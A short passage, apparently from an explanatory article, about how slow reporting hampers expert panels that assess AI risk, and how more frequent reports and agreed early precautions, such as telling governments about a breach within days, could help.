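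Delay may be the hardest problem. The 2023 participants chose questions that would mostly have answers by 2030, but some AI researchers now expect to automate their own work well before then. OpenAI's success rate on the tasks it measured doubled in seven months, so a panel that took a year to report could be describing models that companies had already replaced. Even news of serious incidents can take time to reach the people affected. The breach in Australia happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age.

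The evaluators could shorten the wait by reporting every few months and including some observations that take only weeks. Participants could also agree at the start on precautions to take while the range is still wide, such as telling affected governments about a break-in within days. A specialist who puts the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 could support that rule because the theft of medical records is harmful enough to justify it.
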